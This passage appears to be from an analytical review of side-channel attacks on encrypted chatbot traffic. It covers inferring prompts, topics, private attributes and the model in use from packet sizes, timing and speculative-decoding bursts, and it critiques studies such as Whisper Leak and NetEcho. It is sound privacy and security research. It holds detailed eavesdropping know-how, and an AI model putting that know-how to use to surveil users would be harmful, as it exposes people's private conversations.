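For medical prompts, another person's question from the library was nearly as close to the victim's question as the final guess was. The average similarity across prompt and answer in the medical tests was 69% before NetEcho generated any text, well above the threshold for success. Even in the legal tests it was 52%. The threshold comes from Weiss and colleagues, who tested it in a survey that used single sentences from general conversations and compared only their meaning. The threshold is far too easy to pass in data this uniform, so we can learn little from the 95% success rate.

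The templates account for only part of the baseline, though. NetEcho uses the victim's traffic to choose which examples to fetch, so a good match already reflects some leakage. Scoring a conversation picked at random from the same data would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't report such a score. Whatever each contributes, a medical prompt that resembles the victim's may share the list of diseases and the phrasing of the question but differ in the symptoms, which are the private part.

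The character measure is a stricter test of whether the words were recovered, and NetEcho did well on it in one of the six setups, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that passed tokens to the user one at a time. The recovered answers scored 85% in the medical tests and 86% in the legal ones, compared with 32% and 42% for the fetched examples, and their wording was often close to the original. NetEcho scored only 47% and 49% against GPT-4o's API, where several tokens can share a message. In the legal tests on that API, the recovered answers were slightly further in meaning from the victim's answers than the fetched examples were.

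Matching an answer's meaning is much easier than recovering its words. In the medical tests, the final answers scored 91% on meaning and 49% on characters. The researchers also gave the victim's actual prompt to the model on the observer's computer, and its answer scored 86% on meaning and 27% on characters when compared with the real one. Two models answering the same question independently would score roughly the same, so high scores for meaning are normal among competent answers to a medical question.

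These results cover at most the first 300 tokens of a conversation. The recovered text also got worse as answers grew longer, because a wrong token that fit the lengths could lead to more wrong tokens.

Zhang and colleagues did run a test closer to real use, expanding the legal data to 100 topics and 80,000 conversations, with some topics far rarer than others, at a cost of $1,000. By the same lenient threshold, they succeeded with 98% of conversations on the chatbot and 88% on the API. Average recovery was around 50% for the 5% of conversations least like anything in the library. The method therefore doesn't depend on ten neat categories, but all the conversations were still about contract clauses. The 2024 experiment remains the better guide to an assistant that people ask about anything, and in that experiment the attack recovered the topic of a whole answer 38% of the time.

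### The services have changed since

The 2024 results describe services that have since changed. Of the 16 services Weiss and colleagues listed, 11 leaked token lengths, three possibly did, and two, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, appeared not to. The researchers began contacting the companies around February 1, 2024, and most had fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks of messages. Cloudflare added random padding and said it had seen no malicious use of the attack.

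Weiss and colleagues confirm that OpenAI has fixed the flaw in its service, one of the four in the traffic tests. Microsoft, whose service was also tested, was among the companies that patched theirs. The web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now pad and group their messages, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. Zhang and colleagues left such chatbots out of their attack for this reason. Their attack worked best on a chatbot they had built themselves on top of GPT-4o, using a common web framework that forwarded each token without padding.

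OpenAI's API has changed again since their recordings. McDonald and Bar Or reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had begun adding random text of varying length to each streamed message, and that Microsoft's Azure had followed. OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says the extra text is on by default and that customers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth. NetEcho's results for the GPT-4o API depend on reading text lengths from message sizes, so they apply to traffic without that protection.

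## Can an observer tell what a conversation is about?

Someone monitoring a network for forbidden subjects only needs to know who asked about one, such as a banned protest. Answers about the same subject may share a recognizable pattern of packet sizes and pauses, even when a service sends several tokens at once and an observer can't work out the length of each. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested this in 2025 with an attack they called Whisper Leak. For most of the 28 models they tried, a classifier could separate answers about one sensitive subject from other answers with few mistakes. They also projected that for 17 of the models, an observer could pick out such conversations among 10,000 times as many others without any false alarms. Their data support the classification results well, but the sample is far too small to support the projection.

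### One question in a hundred phrasings

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and had a language model write 100 ways of asking about it. Some were nearly identical, such as "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" A few were broader and asked, for example, how legislation had evolved. The researchers sent each phrasing to each model 100 times, for up to 10,000 target conversations per model. As background, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, on subjects from rainbows to job screening, and sent each one once.

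Caching might have sped up the answers when a question was repeated 100 times, and a classifier might have learned to detect that speedup instead of the subject. The researchers therefore inserted extra spaces at random points in both kinds of question, so that no two requests were identical, and sent all the requests in shuffled order. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to a high value of 1.0 so that the answers would vary.

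For every answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the TLS records and the times between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences. The first, LightGBM, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third, DistilBERT, is a small language model already trained on ordinary text. So that DistilBERT could read the traffic, the researchers sorted the sizes and times into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own token. They ran each classifier on sizes alone, on times alone, and on both.

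The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20. They repeated this five times, with a different split each time, and reported the median score. A good score therefore shows that a classifier could recognize answers to phrasings it had never seen, but not that it would recognize any conversation about money laundering, because most of the test phrasings were rewordings of a question from its training set. The "topic" in this experiment is closer to a single question and its near neighbors, and McDonald and Bar Or say that they have not explored a wider set of related questions.

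### Which services gave the subject away

The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100.0% on AUPRC, where guessing would give about 46%. In the paper's table, 12 models scored above 98% and 17 above 97%, although the paper's text puts 17 above 98%. The table below gives the best of the three classifiers' scores for selected models.

| Model and host | Tokens per message (estimate) | Sizes only | Times only | Best overall |
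|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 1 | 99.9% | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
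| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 1 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Sizes revealed more than times for 24 of the 28 models. Averaged over all 28, the classifiers scored about 90% with sizes and about 70% with times. Several figures in the "Average" row of the paper's table don't match the columns above them. For example, the row gives 97.1% for the LSTM on sizes, but the column averages 89.4%. The paper uses the higher figure to argue that the LSTM was generally the best classifier on sizes, but the true averages for the three classifiers are within about a point of each other.

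In a December 2025 podcast interview with McDonald and Bar Or, Bar Or said it was surprising how powerful it was to combine sizes with times. But the combination made a large difference only for Claude 3 Haiku, where sizes and times each scored about 80% alone and 91.2% together. On average, adding times to sizes raised the score by a point or less. Times were slightly more useful than sizes for Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens in each message.

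The reason some services leaked so much less than others is less clear. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the Gemini and Nova models may have a different architecture or group their tokens more aggressively. Grouping could explain the result for Gemini but not for Nova Pro, which by their own estimate sent one token at a time. It also did little for Qwen2.5 Plus, which scored 99.1% despite sending more than four tokens at a time. The host also made a difference, since GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% when OpenAI served it and 89.7% when Microsoft did. The leak therefore depends partly on how a company runs and delivers a model, and an observer may need to train a separate classifier for each service.

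In the interview, McDonald and Bar Or described a live demonstration in which the classifier's estimate that the conversation was about money laundering rose almost to certainty while the answer was still arriving. The classifier must therefore have used information from the early part of the sequence, rather than relying only on the typical total length of answers about money laundering.

McDonald and Bar Or studied the effects of data volume and temperature on one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. They recorded 121,111 conversations, with 9.4 unrelated ones for each target conversation. All three classifiers improved with more training data, and DistilBERT improved the most. The 100 target questions were the same as before, so the gain came from more recordings of those questions and a wider range of unrelated conversations.

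The experiment varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Scores seemed to fall slightly as answers became more random, but the difference between the lower and higher settings was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Varied wording evidently did not hide the topic, though the test could have missed a small effect.

### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Nearly half the conversations in the test were about money laundering. On a real network almost none would be, and precision falls as targets become rarer. Suppose there are R unrelated conversations for every target. If a classifier finds a share r of the targets (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the unrelated conversations (its false positive rate), then

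precision = r / (r + R × f).

For each target in the traffic, the classifier raises r correct alarms and R × f false ones. With a recall of 20%, its precision would be:

| False positive rate | 10 unrelated per target | 1,000 per target | 10,000 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 67% | 17% |

Even a classifier that wrongly flags only one unrelated conversation in 10,000 can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If it finds 5% of the targets, and they are as rare as in the last column, its precision is 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or just under 5%, so about 19 of every 20 people it flags would have asked about something else.

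McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision at this ratio for 17 models at 5%, 10% and 20% recall, and for eight of those models at 50% recall too. When Microsoft announced the research in November 2025, it said that nearly every conversation such an observer flagged would be about the sensitive topic. The formula gives 100% precision only if the false positive rate is exactly zero. The researchers' test produced no false alarms, and how much that reveals about the true rate depends on how many unrelated conversations the test included.

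The paper never gives that number, and its account of the data split assigns all the unrelated conversations to training and validation, which would leave none for the test. The results, however, point to about 2,343, which is a fifth of 11,716. For four models, the reported precision at 50% recall is 10.5%. A single false alarm among 2,343 conversations produces exactly this figure:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 1/2,343) = 10.5%.

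The lowest AUPRC scores also fit this. A test with 2,343 unrelated conversations and 2,000 targets has a chance level of 46%, and the four lowest scores are between 46.2% and 46.6%.

In a test of this size, one false alarm lowers the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%, and no value in between is possible. A similar drop occurs at lower recall. For Claude 3 Haiku, the reported precision is 100% at 5% recall and 2.3% at 10%, which is what one false alarm would cause. The 100% figures therefore mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms on a couple of thousand conversations.

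A statistical rule of thumb is that if an error never occurs in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,343 trials, the limit is about 0.0013. A classifier with that false positive rate would have a precision of 0.4% at 5% recall and just under 4% at 50% recall. Even if the researchers had tested all 11,716 unrelated conversations without an error, the limit would be 0.00026, and precision at 5% recall could still be as low as 1.9%. To show that at least half the alarms were correct at that recall, they would have needed to test about 600,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm. According to the interview with McDonald and Bar Or, one machine took about a week to collect the data for one service, so it would need roughly half a year for a test that large.

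Website fingerprinting researchers have faced this problem before. In *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang (2018) reports only a lower bound on precision when a test produces fewer than ten false alarms and the targets are very rare. In his example, a classifier raises two false alarms on 50,000 pages. With 1,000 unrelated pages per target, its calculated precision is 90%, but he would report only that it is at least 70%.

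The true false positive rates may be far below these limits. For Mistral Large, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, and an observer content with 5% recall could set a very strict threshold. But some of the researchers' choices favor the attack. They reported the best classifier for each model, whereas a real observer would have to choose both the classifier and the threshold in advance. Fixing the threshold in advance made the 2008 attack on encrypted phone calls less accurate.

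McDonald and Bar Or partly acknowledge this, writing that their projections extrapolate from the test set and that results in practice would depend on the traffic and its mix of topics. Microsoft adds that the volume and diversity of the data limit the estimates. Yet the paper also calls its results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, which is hard to reconcile with a projection that could be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

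The attack could do harm even with low precision. At 0.4% precision, a flagged conversation would be about 40 times as likely as an average one to concern the target subject. A police force that can easily look further into each alarm might find the attack useful, and its investigations would harm the many people wrongly flagged. An attack with high precision can also do harm when its recall is low. Wang points out that a whistleblower facing a 10% chance of exposure at each visit to a sensitive page may decide not to visit at all.

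### What would make monitoring easier

The ratio of 10,000 to one describes mass surveillance. An observer interested in a small group, such as the staff of a newspaper known to be investigating a bank, may face a ratio closer to ten to one. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives 95% precision at 20% recall. On the published evidence, such targeted monitoring is a much more credible threat than searching a whole country's traffic.

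Repeated conversations make a user easier to flag. If the classifier has a 20% chance of catching each conversation on the subject, and its misses are independent, it has an 89% chance of flagging someone at least once in ten such conversations. McDonald and Bar Or likewise expect several suspicious conversations from the same person to raise an observer's confidence. But false alarms accumulate too. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 innocent conversations has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. An observer could separate the two kinds of user by counting alarms per person only if false alarms occurred at random. They probably don't, since someone who often asks about banking law is likely to set off the same classifier repeatedly.

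The observer can also decide what to look for after recording the traffic. In the interview, McDonald and Bar Or warned that someone could store encrypted traffic today and train a classifier later. This works best if the service hasn't changed in the meantime, because the observer needs sample answers from the same model, delivered in the same way. Providers replace their models often, and OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft have added protections since the researchers made their recordings.

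### What would make it harder

The background questions were selected at random, so few can have resembled a legal question about financial crime. On a real network, many false alarms would probably come from people asking whether tax evasion or insider trading is illegal, because a chatbot's answers to such questions are likely to have a similar structure. Bar Or recalled trying questions about money and about laundering machines, which the classifier correctly did not flag. These questions share only a word with the target and probably get different answers, so neighboring legal questions would have been a harder test.

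Each recording also contained only one short question and its answer, whereas real users paste in documents, ask follow-up questions and change the subject halfway. McDonald and Bar Or think longer conversations probably leak more because they give the classifier a richer sequence, but they did not test any. Longer conversations could also leak less. For example, a request to summarize a contract that happens to mention money laundering will produce an answer quite unlike those the classifier was trained on.

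An observer watching for many subjects would need training examples of each one from every service they want to cover, and each subject would add false alarms. If 100 classifiers each wrongly flag one conversation in 10,000, up to 1% of ordinary conversations would trigger a false alarm.

The recordings were also cleaner than most real traffic, because the researchers sent requests from cloud machines through the providers' APIs and knew where each answer began and ended. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) describes the same weakness in laboratory studies of web browsing.

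Their study tested fingerprinting under more realistic conditions. They ran a Tor relay and used real users' traffic, whose destinations they did not know, as the background. They added visits to monitored pages that they had generated themselves, for a total of over 800,000 recordings. With ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one, the best attack had 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall, so fingerprinting can work on real traffic. However, precision depends on that ratio. If all the errors were false alarms on unmonitored pages, the false positive rate was about 0.4%. With 10,000 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, about 2% of the same classifier's alarms would then be correct at the same threshold.

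A stricter classifier would do better than that. Wang modified existing website fingerprinting attacks to reject any match they were unsure of. With about 1,000 visits to other pages for each visit to a sensitive one, this raised the best precision from 1.4% to 78% while keeping recall at 20% or more. He tested this on 50,000 pages outside the sensitive set, which appears to be around 20 times the number of unrelated conversations in the Whisper Leak test. Because the two problems are related, high precision for rare targets is plausible for chatbots too.

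No one appears to have published a comparable test on chatbot traffic by late 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues ran only closed-world tests. *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 paper on finding unauthorized AI software in companies, still cites Whisper Leak as its evidence that traffic reveals the topic of a prompt. It also lists practical drawbacks of traffic analysis, including that it requires a place on the network to record from and trained models for each provider, and that it yields only a probability.

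## What does the pace of generation give away?

McDonald and Bar Or trained their classifiers on the pauses in an answer as well as its packet sizes, which did not require knowing what caused the pauses. One cause is speculative decoding, which lets a server produce predictable text faster than surprising text. Three research groups have tested what an observer can learn from the resulting timing. The timing can be enough to identify a prompt from a list the observer has prepared, but it reveals much less about prompts that are not on the list.

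### Why easy words arrive in bursts

A language model has to write its tokens one after another, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single step. Speculative decoding uses this by pairing the large model with a faster source of guesses, often a much smaller "draft" model. In each round, the draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and discards the rest. It then adds one token of its own, which either replaces the rejected guess or, if it kept them all, follows the last one.

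Suppose a story begins with "Once", every word is a single token, and the draft model guesses four tokens per round. The large model's own token is in bold:

| Round | Guess | Added to the answer | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upon a time there | upon a time there **was** | 5 |
| 2 | a little girl who | a **dentist** | 2 |
| 3 | who lived in a | **named** | 1 |
| 4 | John and he lived | **Gulliver** | 1 |

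The nine tokens take four steps instead of nine. The stock opening arrives as a burst of five tokens, while "named" and "Gulliver" take one step each. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* explains that even a step with no correct guess yields one token. If the story had been about a little girl who lived in a forest, the second step would have added five tokens, so the number of tokens per step (5, 2, 1, 1) depends on the story's text.

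Real systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the check is a matter of probability. If the draft model gives a token x the probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the large model accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

This rule leaves the large model's choice of words statistically unchanged, so users get the same quality of text, only sooner. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, give the average time per token as

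(drafting time + checking time) / τ,

where τ is the average number of tokens a round adds. They measured τ with a small open model and seven guesses per round. It was 5.57 for mathematics, 5.12 for code and 3.49 for everyday chat. If every round takes equally long, code therefore appears about one and a half times as fast as chat.

An observer can see this rhythm in two ways. Some servers send all the tokens from a round in one message, whose size shows roughly how many there were. Others send each token separately, so a burst appears as several messages close together followed by a pause.

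### Two prompts, two topics and ten languages

Some ways of speeding up a model, such as storing its numbers at lower precision, don't change the rhythm of its output because they save the same amount of work on every token. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied techniques that save more work on some tokens than on others, including speculative decoding and several related methods.

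The researchers first tested open models on their own server with two possible prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. They recorded about 100 answers in advance and fitted a simple statistical model to the gaps between packets. They also limited answers to 150 tokens so that length could not reveal the prompt. For all five techniques they tested, the model identified the prompt nearly 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this is close to the easiest test possible, because the two prompts produce text near opposite extremes of predictability.

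The second test was closer to ordinary use. Simulated users asked for either medical advice or help with programming and then continued the conversation for eight rounds. A classifier trained on separate conversations told the two topics apart with an accuracy of 89.5% to 99.8%, depending on the technique, where chance was again 50%. It did better as conversations grew longer. The classifier may have needed little more than the average speed, because code is much more predictable than chat, as DeepSeek's figures show. The result therefore doesn't show that medical advice has a recognizable rhythm of its own, and medical and legal advice would probably be harder to tell apart.

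Carlini and Nasr first checked whether the speed of commercial services depended on the text. They compared easy requests, such as counting to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both equally fast. Later preview versions were 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones. OpenAI had not said which technique it used, but the attack only requires that speed varies with the text.

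With the two number prompts, the researchers identified the right one 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60% at first. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets no longer matched the gaps between tokens. But each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could use a packet's size to work out how many tokens it held. Correcting for this raised accuracy to 100%.

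ChatGPT's website was a harder target than the programming interfaces. The simple statistical model did poorly there, so Carlini and Nasr trained a small neural network on both packet times and packet sizes:

| Task on ChatGPT's website | Chance | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 50% | 79% | 82% |
| Which of ten languages | 10% | 49% | 48% |

The language test used three-paragraph stories, and the network did especially well on German, Russian and Chinese. Sizes alone may explain some of that, because Russian and Chinese characters usually take two or three bytes each, while an English letter takes one. The topic test used 40 questions, each asked 20 times. Carlini and Nasr don't say whether these questions also appeared in the training data. If they did, the network could have learned to recognize particular questions rather than topics.

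The fingerprints also went out of date at different speeds for different models. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it for a month. Its accuracy stayed the same on the Claude models and declined gradually on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, the attack worked until about the end of the month, when its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

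In an active variant, an attacker who could add text to someone else's prompt recovered private details such as phone numbers from open models, but only under strong assumptions.

### One question out of fifty

In *Privacy Risks of Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) considered a hypothetical health chatbot that answers a fixed set of common questions, such as "What causes Shingles?", and an observer who knows the whole set. Identifying one of their 50 questions takes 5.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for distinguishing between two prompts. They recorded each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the packet sizes, and tested it on five new recordings of each question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

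The researchers tried four kinds of speculative decoding, which differ in where the guesses come from:

| Scheme | Source of the guesses | Best accuracy | At temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | about 100% | 100% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95% | 49% |
| LADE | The model's own earlier output | 92% | 66% |
| EAGLE | A small module attached to the main model | 78% | 45% |

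Temperature strongly affected accuracy for every scheme except REST. At low temperatures a model tends to answer the same question in nearly the same words, so the pattern of right and wrong guesses repeats. With EAGLE, accuracy fell from 77.6% at a temperature of 0.3 to 65.6% at 0.6, 44.8% at 0.8 and 24.0% at 1.0. Wei and colleagues attribute REST's steady results to its stored conversations, which produce more correct guesses and a more stable pattern.

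The paper's headline figure of more than 90% accuracy does not apply to every scheme it tested. The figure comes from the first version, which covered three schemes. A revision added EAGLE, running on the widely used serving software vLLM, where the best result was 77.6%. The revised paper's conclusion still gives more than 90% for models hosted on vLLM, which contradicts its own results. Even for the original three schemes, the figure reflects favorable conditions, since two of them scored below 70% on the main set of questions at a temperature of 0.8.

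The vLLM test is also the most realistic of the four. The server was in the cloud, the client was more than 1,500 miles away, and the researchers captured the encrypted packets between them. They compared their own attack, which uses packet sizes, with Carlini and Nasr's, which uses packet timing. For the timing attack, the researchers changed vLLM to send every token separately. Timing identified the right question at most 14.4% of the time, and that fell to 6.4% when they simulated a heavily loaded server. Timing can evidently separate two very different prompts over the internet, but it is too noisy to separate 50 similar ones reliably.

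Packet sizes worked better partly because they reflect the lengths of the tokens as well as their number. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues repeated the test on the other schemes with every token padded to the same size, so that packet sizes revealed only the number of tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, the classifier identified the question about 80% of the time with BiLD and 40% to 50% of the time with LADE. At 1.0, its accuracy was about 30% with BiLD and 20% with LADE. The number of tokens per round can therefore identify a question by itself, though token lengths make identification much more accurate.

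Questions that all began the same way did not protect the user. With 50 questions of the form "What are the symptoms of…", the observer's accuracy was at least as high as before for BiLD and about the same for the other two original schemes. Rewording the questions helped much more. In one test, the observer trained on the original questions while the user asked versions that ChatGPT had rephrased, such as "What is the underlying cause of shingles?" instead of "What causes Shingles?" At a temperature of 0.8, this cut accuracy from 100% to 40% with REST, from 49% to 20% with BiLD and from 66% to 14% with LADE.

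In a further test, the observer didn't know the questions. The researchers trained the classifier on a different list of 50 diseases and counted a guess as correct if a language model judged that the guessed disease shared symptoms with the real one. The classifier was right 35% to 36% of the time with REST and 23% to 25% with the other two schemes, compared with 6% for picking a disease from the list at random. Some of this success may come from diseases the classifier had already seen, because the question about symptoms of the common cold appears word for word in both lists, and stroke, diabetes, depression and heart failure appear in both in some form.

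REST also exposed information to its own customers. Its guesses come from stored text, so when several tokens arrive together, the customer learns that the store contains them. The researchers recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by watching which tokens in their own answers arrived together. A company that fills such a store with private conversations risks revealing them even if no one is watching the network.

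### Private details in medicine and finance

An observer might want to learn one fact about the person asking a question, rather than identify the whole question. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical and financial applications. Their attack uses packet sizes and times to estimate the size of each token and to tell whether the server used a speedup such as speculative decoding to produce it. They predicted private attributes with 71% to 92% accuracy on vLLM and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

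These ranges are hard to interpret because the abstract that reports them doesn't give a chance level for any task. An accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no attribute, but it is five times chance for an attribute with ten equally common values. A high figure can also mislead, since a program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate about a condition that 90% of the test patients don't have. Still, the wide range on ChatGPT suggests that an observer could not count on learning any given attribute.

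### From a prepared list to free conversation

In Carlini and Nasr's tests with number prompts and Wei and colleagues' main tests, the observer knows every prompt the user might send and can send each one many times beforehand to learn its pattern. Some real services come close to this. A customer service bot with a menu of standard questions gives an observer a short list of likely prompts, and its operator may set a low temperature to keep the answers consistent. The results on known prompts are a reasonable guide for such a bot.

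These results are a poor guide to open conversation with a general assistant. People phrase things in their own way and refer back to earlier messages, so their exact prompt is unlikely to be on any list. Accuracy dropped after a simple rewording, which suggests that much of it came from recognizing particular answers and much less from recognizing their subject. The patterns may also be less repeatable on some commercial services, as Zhang and colleagues found with OpenAI's bursts.

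Information about the kind of text does seem to carry over, because code, mathematics and chat differ in how predictable they are, regardless of the exact wording. Pouryousef and colleagues used timing alone to sort prompts into six broad categories with 55% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Their closed-world test didn't isolate the effect of speculative decoding, but it fits with Carlini and Nasr's results on medical and programming conversations, where accuracy also rose as the conversation went on. An observer might therefore learn from the timing that someone was programming, but little about what the program was for.

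### Longer guesses on live services

Most of these attacks date from 2024, and speculative decoding has spread since then. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google has reported using it in several products, including AI Overviews in its search engine, and that the main software packages for serving models support it. Many newer models use multi-token prediction, in which a module built for the model guesses several tokens ahead, so the operator doesn't need a separate draft model.

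DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence from a live service. Its earlier production system guessed one token ahead. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with DSpark, which guesses a longer block, and tested it on real users' traffic. Users of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model got answers 60% to 85% faster at the same total output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report for a later model, describes the same system with five guesses per round. Other operators make similar choices. *DMTP* (2026), a paper on faster guessing, describes a production setup with four guesses per round.

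Guessing more tokens per round can make the pace of generation more revealing. With one guess, a round adds either one or two tokens, so the count carries at most one bit of information. With five guesses, a round adds one to six tokens, and the limit rises to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The real amount is lower because some counts are much more common than others. On DeepSeek's larger V4 model, vLLM (2026) found that the first of seven guesses was accepted more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%.

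DSpark also changes how many guesses the large model checks, which could increase or reduce what the pace reveals. The model checks more guesses when DSpark's confidence in them is high, which again depends on the text, and fewer when the server is busy, to leave computation for other users. Server load can therefore change how many tokens each round adds to the same answer, although Wei and colleagues assumed that load would not affect their size fingerprints. An observer might need examples recorded under similar load, or the text might still affect the pattern more than load does. The DeepSeek papers measure speed, not leakage, so they don't show which effect is larger.

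## Can an observer tell which model or agent is in use?

The speed at which an answer streams depends on the model and the hardware as well as on the text. Researchers have used this to identify models from their encrypted traffic. They have also extended the idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as web search. A classifier can usually identify the right model or agent when the candidates are known in advance. Knowing which agent someone uses can reveal much about them, which is rarely true of the model.

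### Why models differ in rhythm

A server computes each token using the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. A larger model usually uses more parameters for each token, so its tokens come more slowly. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Have Rhythm* with 16 small open models on one graphics card. The average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 9.9 milliseconds for a Gemma model with nine billion.

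Architecture also affects the time between tokens. A Granite model with three billion parameters took 7.2 milliseconds per token, slightly longer than a Llama model with eight billion. When the researchers made six models repeat the same text on the same machine, the gaps between tokens still differed in average length, regularity and occasional spikes.

Hardware had the largest effect. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card increased the average gaps to between 20 and 140 milliseconds. Serving software also affects the pattern through speculative decoding and the way it groups tokens into packets. A fingerprint therefore depends on both the model and the equipment running it, and may change when the operator buys new chips.

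On a local network, the average gaps between packets rose by less than a millisecond. With the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, they rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, probably because the tunneling service that connected the two machines bundled many tokens into each packet. A constant delay would not have widened the gaps, because it cancels out when an observer subtracts one arrival time from the next. Individual gaps also varied so much that the models' timings overlapped heavily.

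A neural network trained on the raw sizes and times memorized its examples and failed on new ones. It did much better with 36 summary statistics, such as the regularity of the gaps, calculated over half-second windows. It then identified most of the models with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.85 out of a possible 1. Closely related Phi models scored only 0.6 to 0.7.

### Ten commercial models

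Alhazbi and colleagues next recorded ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites. They trained a classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it under three conditions:

| Test recordings | F1 score (weighted average) |
|---|---|
| Another day | 85% |
| A network in Sweden, after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Through a VPN server in Germany | 71% |

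These are good scores for a choice among ten models, but they don't show how much rhythm contributes alone, since the 36 statistics also draw on packet sizes. The tests were also smaller than they look, because the items the classifier labeled overlap. Each item covered about 13 seconds of traffic and started 0.4 seconds after the one before, so the 1,000 seconds of traffic used for each condition contain only about 75 non-overlapping items.

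Many of the classifier's mistakes were between models from the same company, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An observer can often identify the company from the network addresses, and then needs the classifier only to tell that company's models apart, which is where it was weakest.

### A benchmark of 60,000 exchanges

Pouryousef and colleagues built a much larger collection of 60,000 exchanges by sending 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times. There were ten prompts each for summarization, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. The researchers ran all the models themselves, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The ten chat models were open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters.

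The abstract gives higher accuracies than the detailed results, and the paper does not reconcile them:

| What the observer infers | Chance | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Category of prompt | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |

The lower figures are safer to use, because the paper shows how the researchers obtained them.

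The researchers kept all 100 repeats of each prompt together, in either the training data or the test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognizing prompts it had already seen. They did the same with the agents' tasks.

The 60,000 exchanges contain only 60 different prompts. In each round of the category test, the classifier was trained on 48 prompts and tested on the other 12, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on the many other ways people might phrase such requests. The 95.7% accuracy in identifying models comes from an analysis of 600 recordings, one for each pair of model and prompt, of which the classifier got 574 right.

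The most useful features for identifying models described bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Burst features alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for timing. The smallest burst in an answer was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software may add metadata that differs between models. If so, the classifier partly relied on that metadata. Using the same metadata for all of a company's models would remove that clue, though the timing result suggests that the models would still be partly identifiable.

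The classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base. It recognized all 60 recordings of one and 58 of the other, which had extra training in scientific reasoning. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty.

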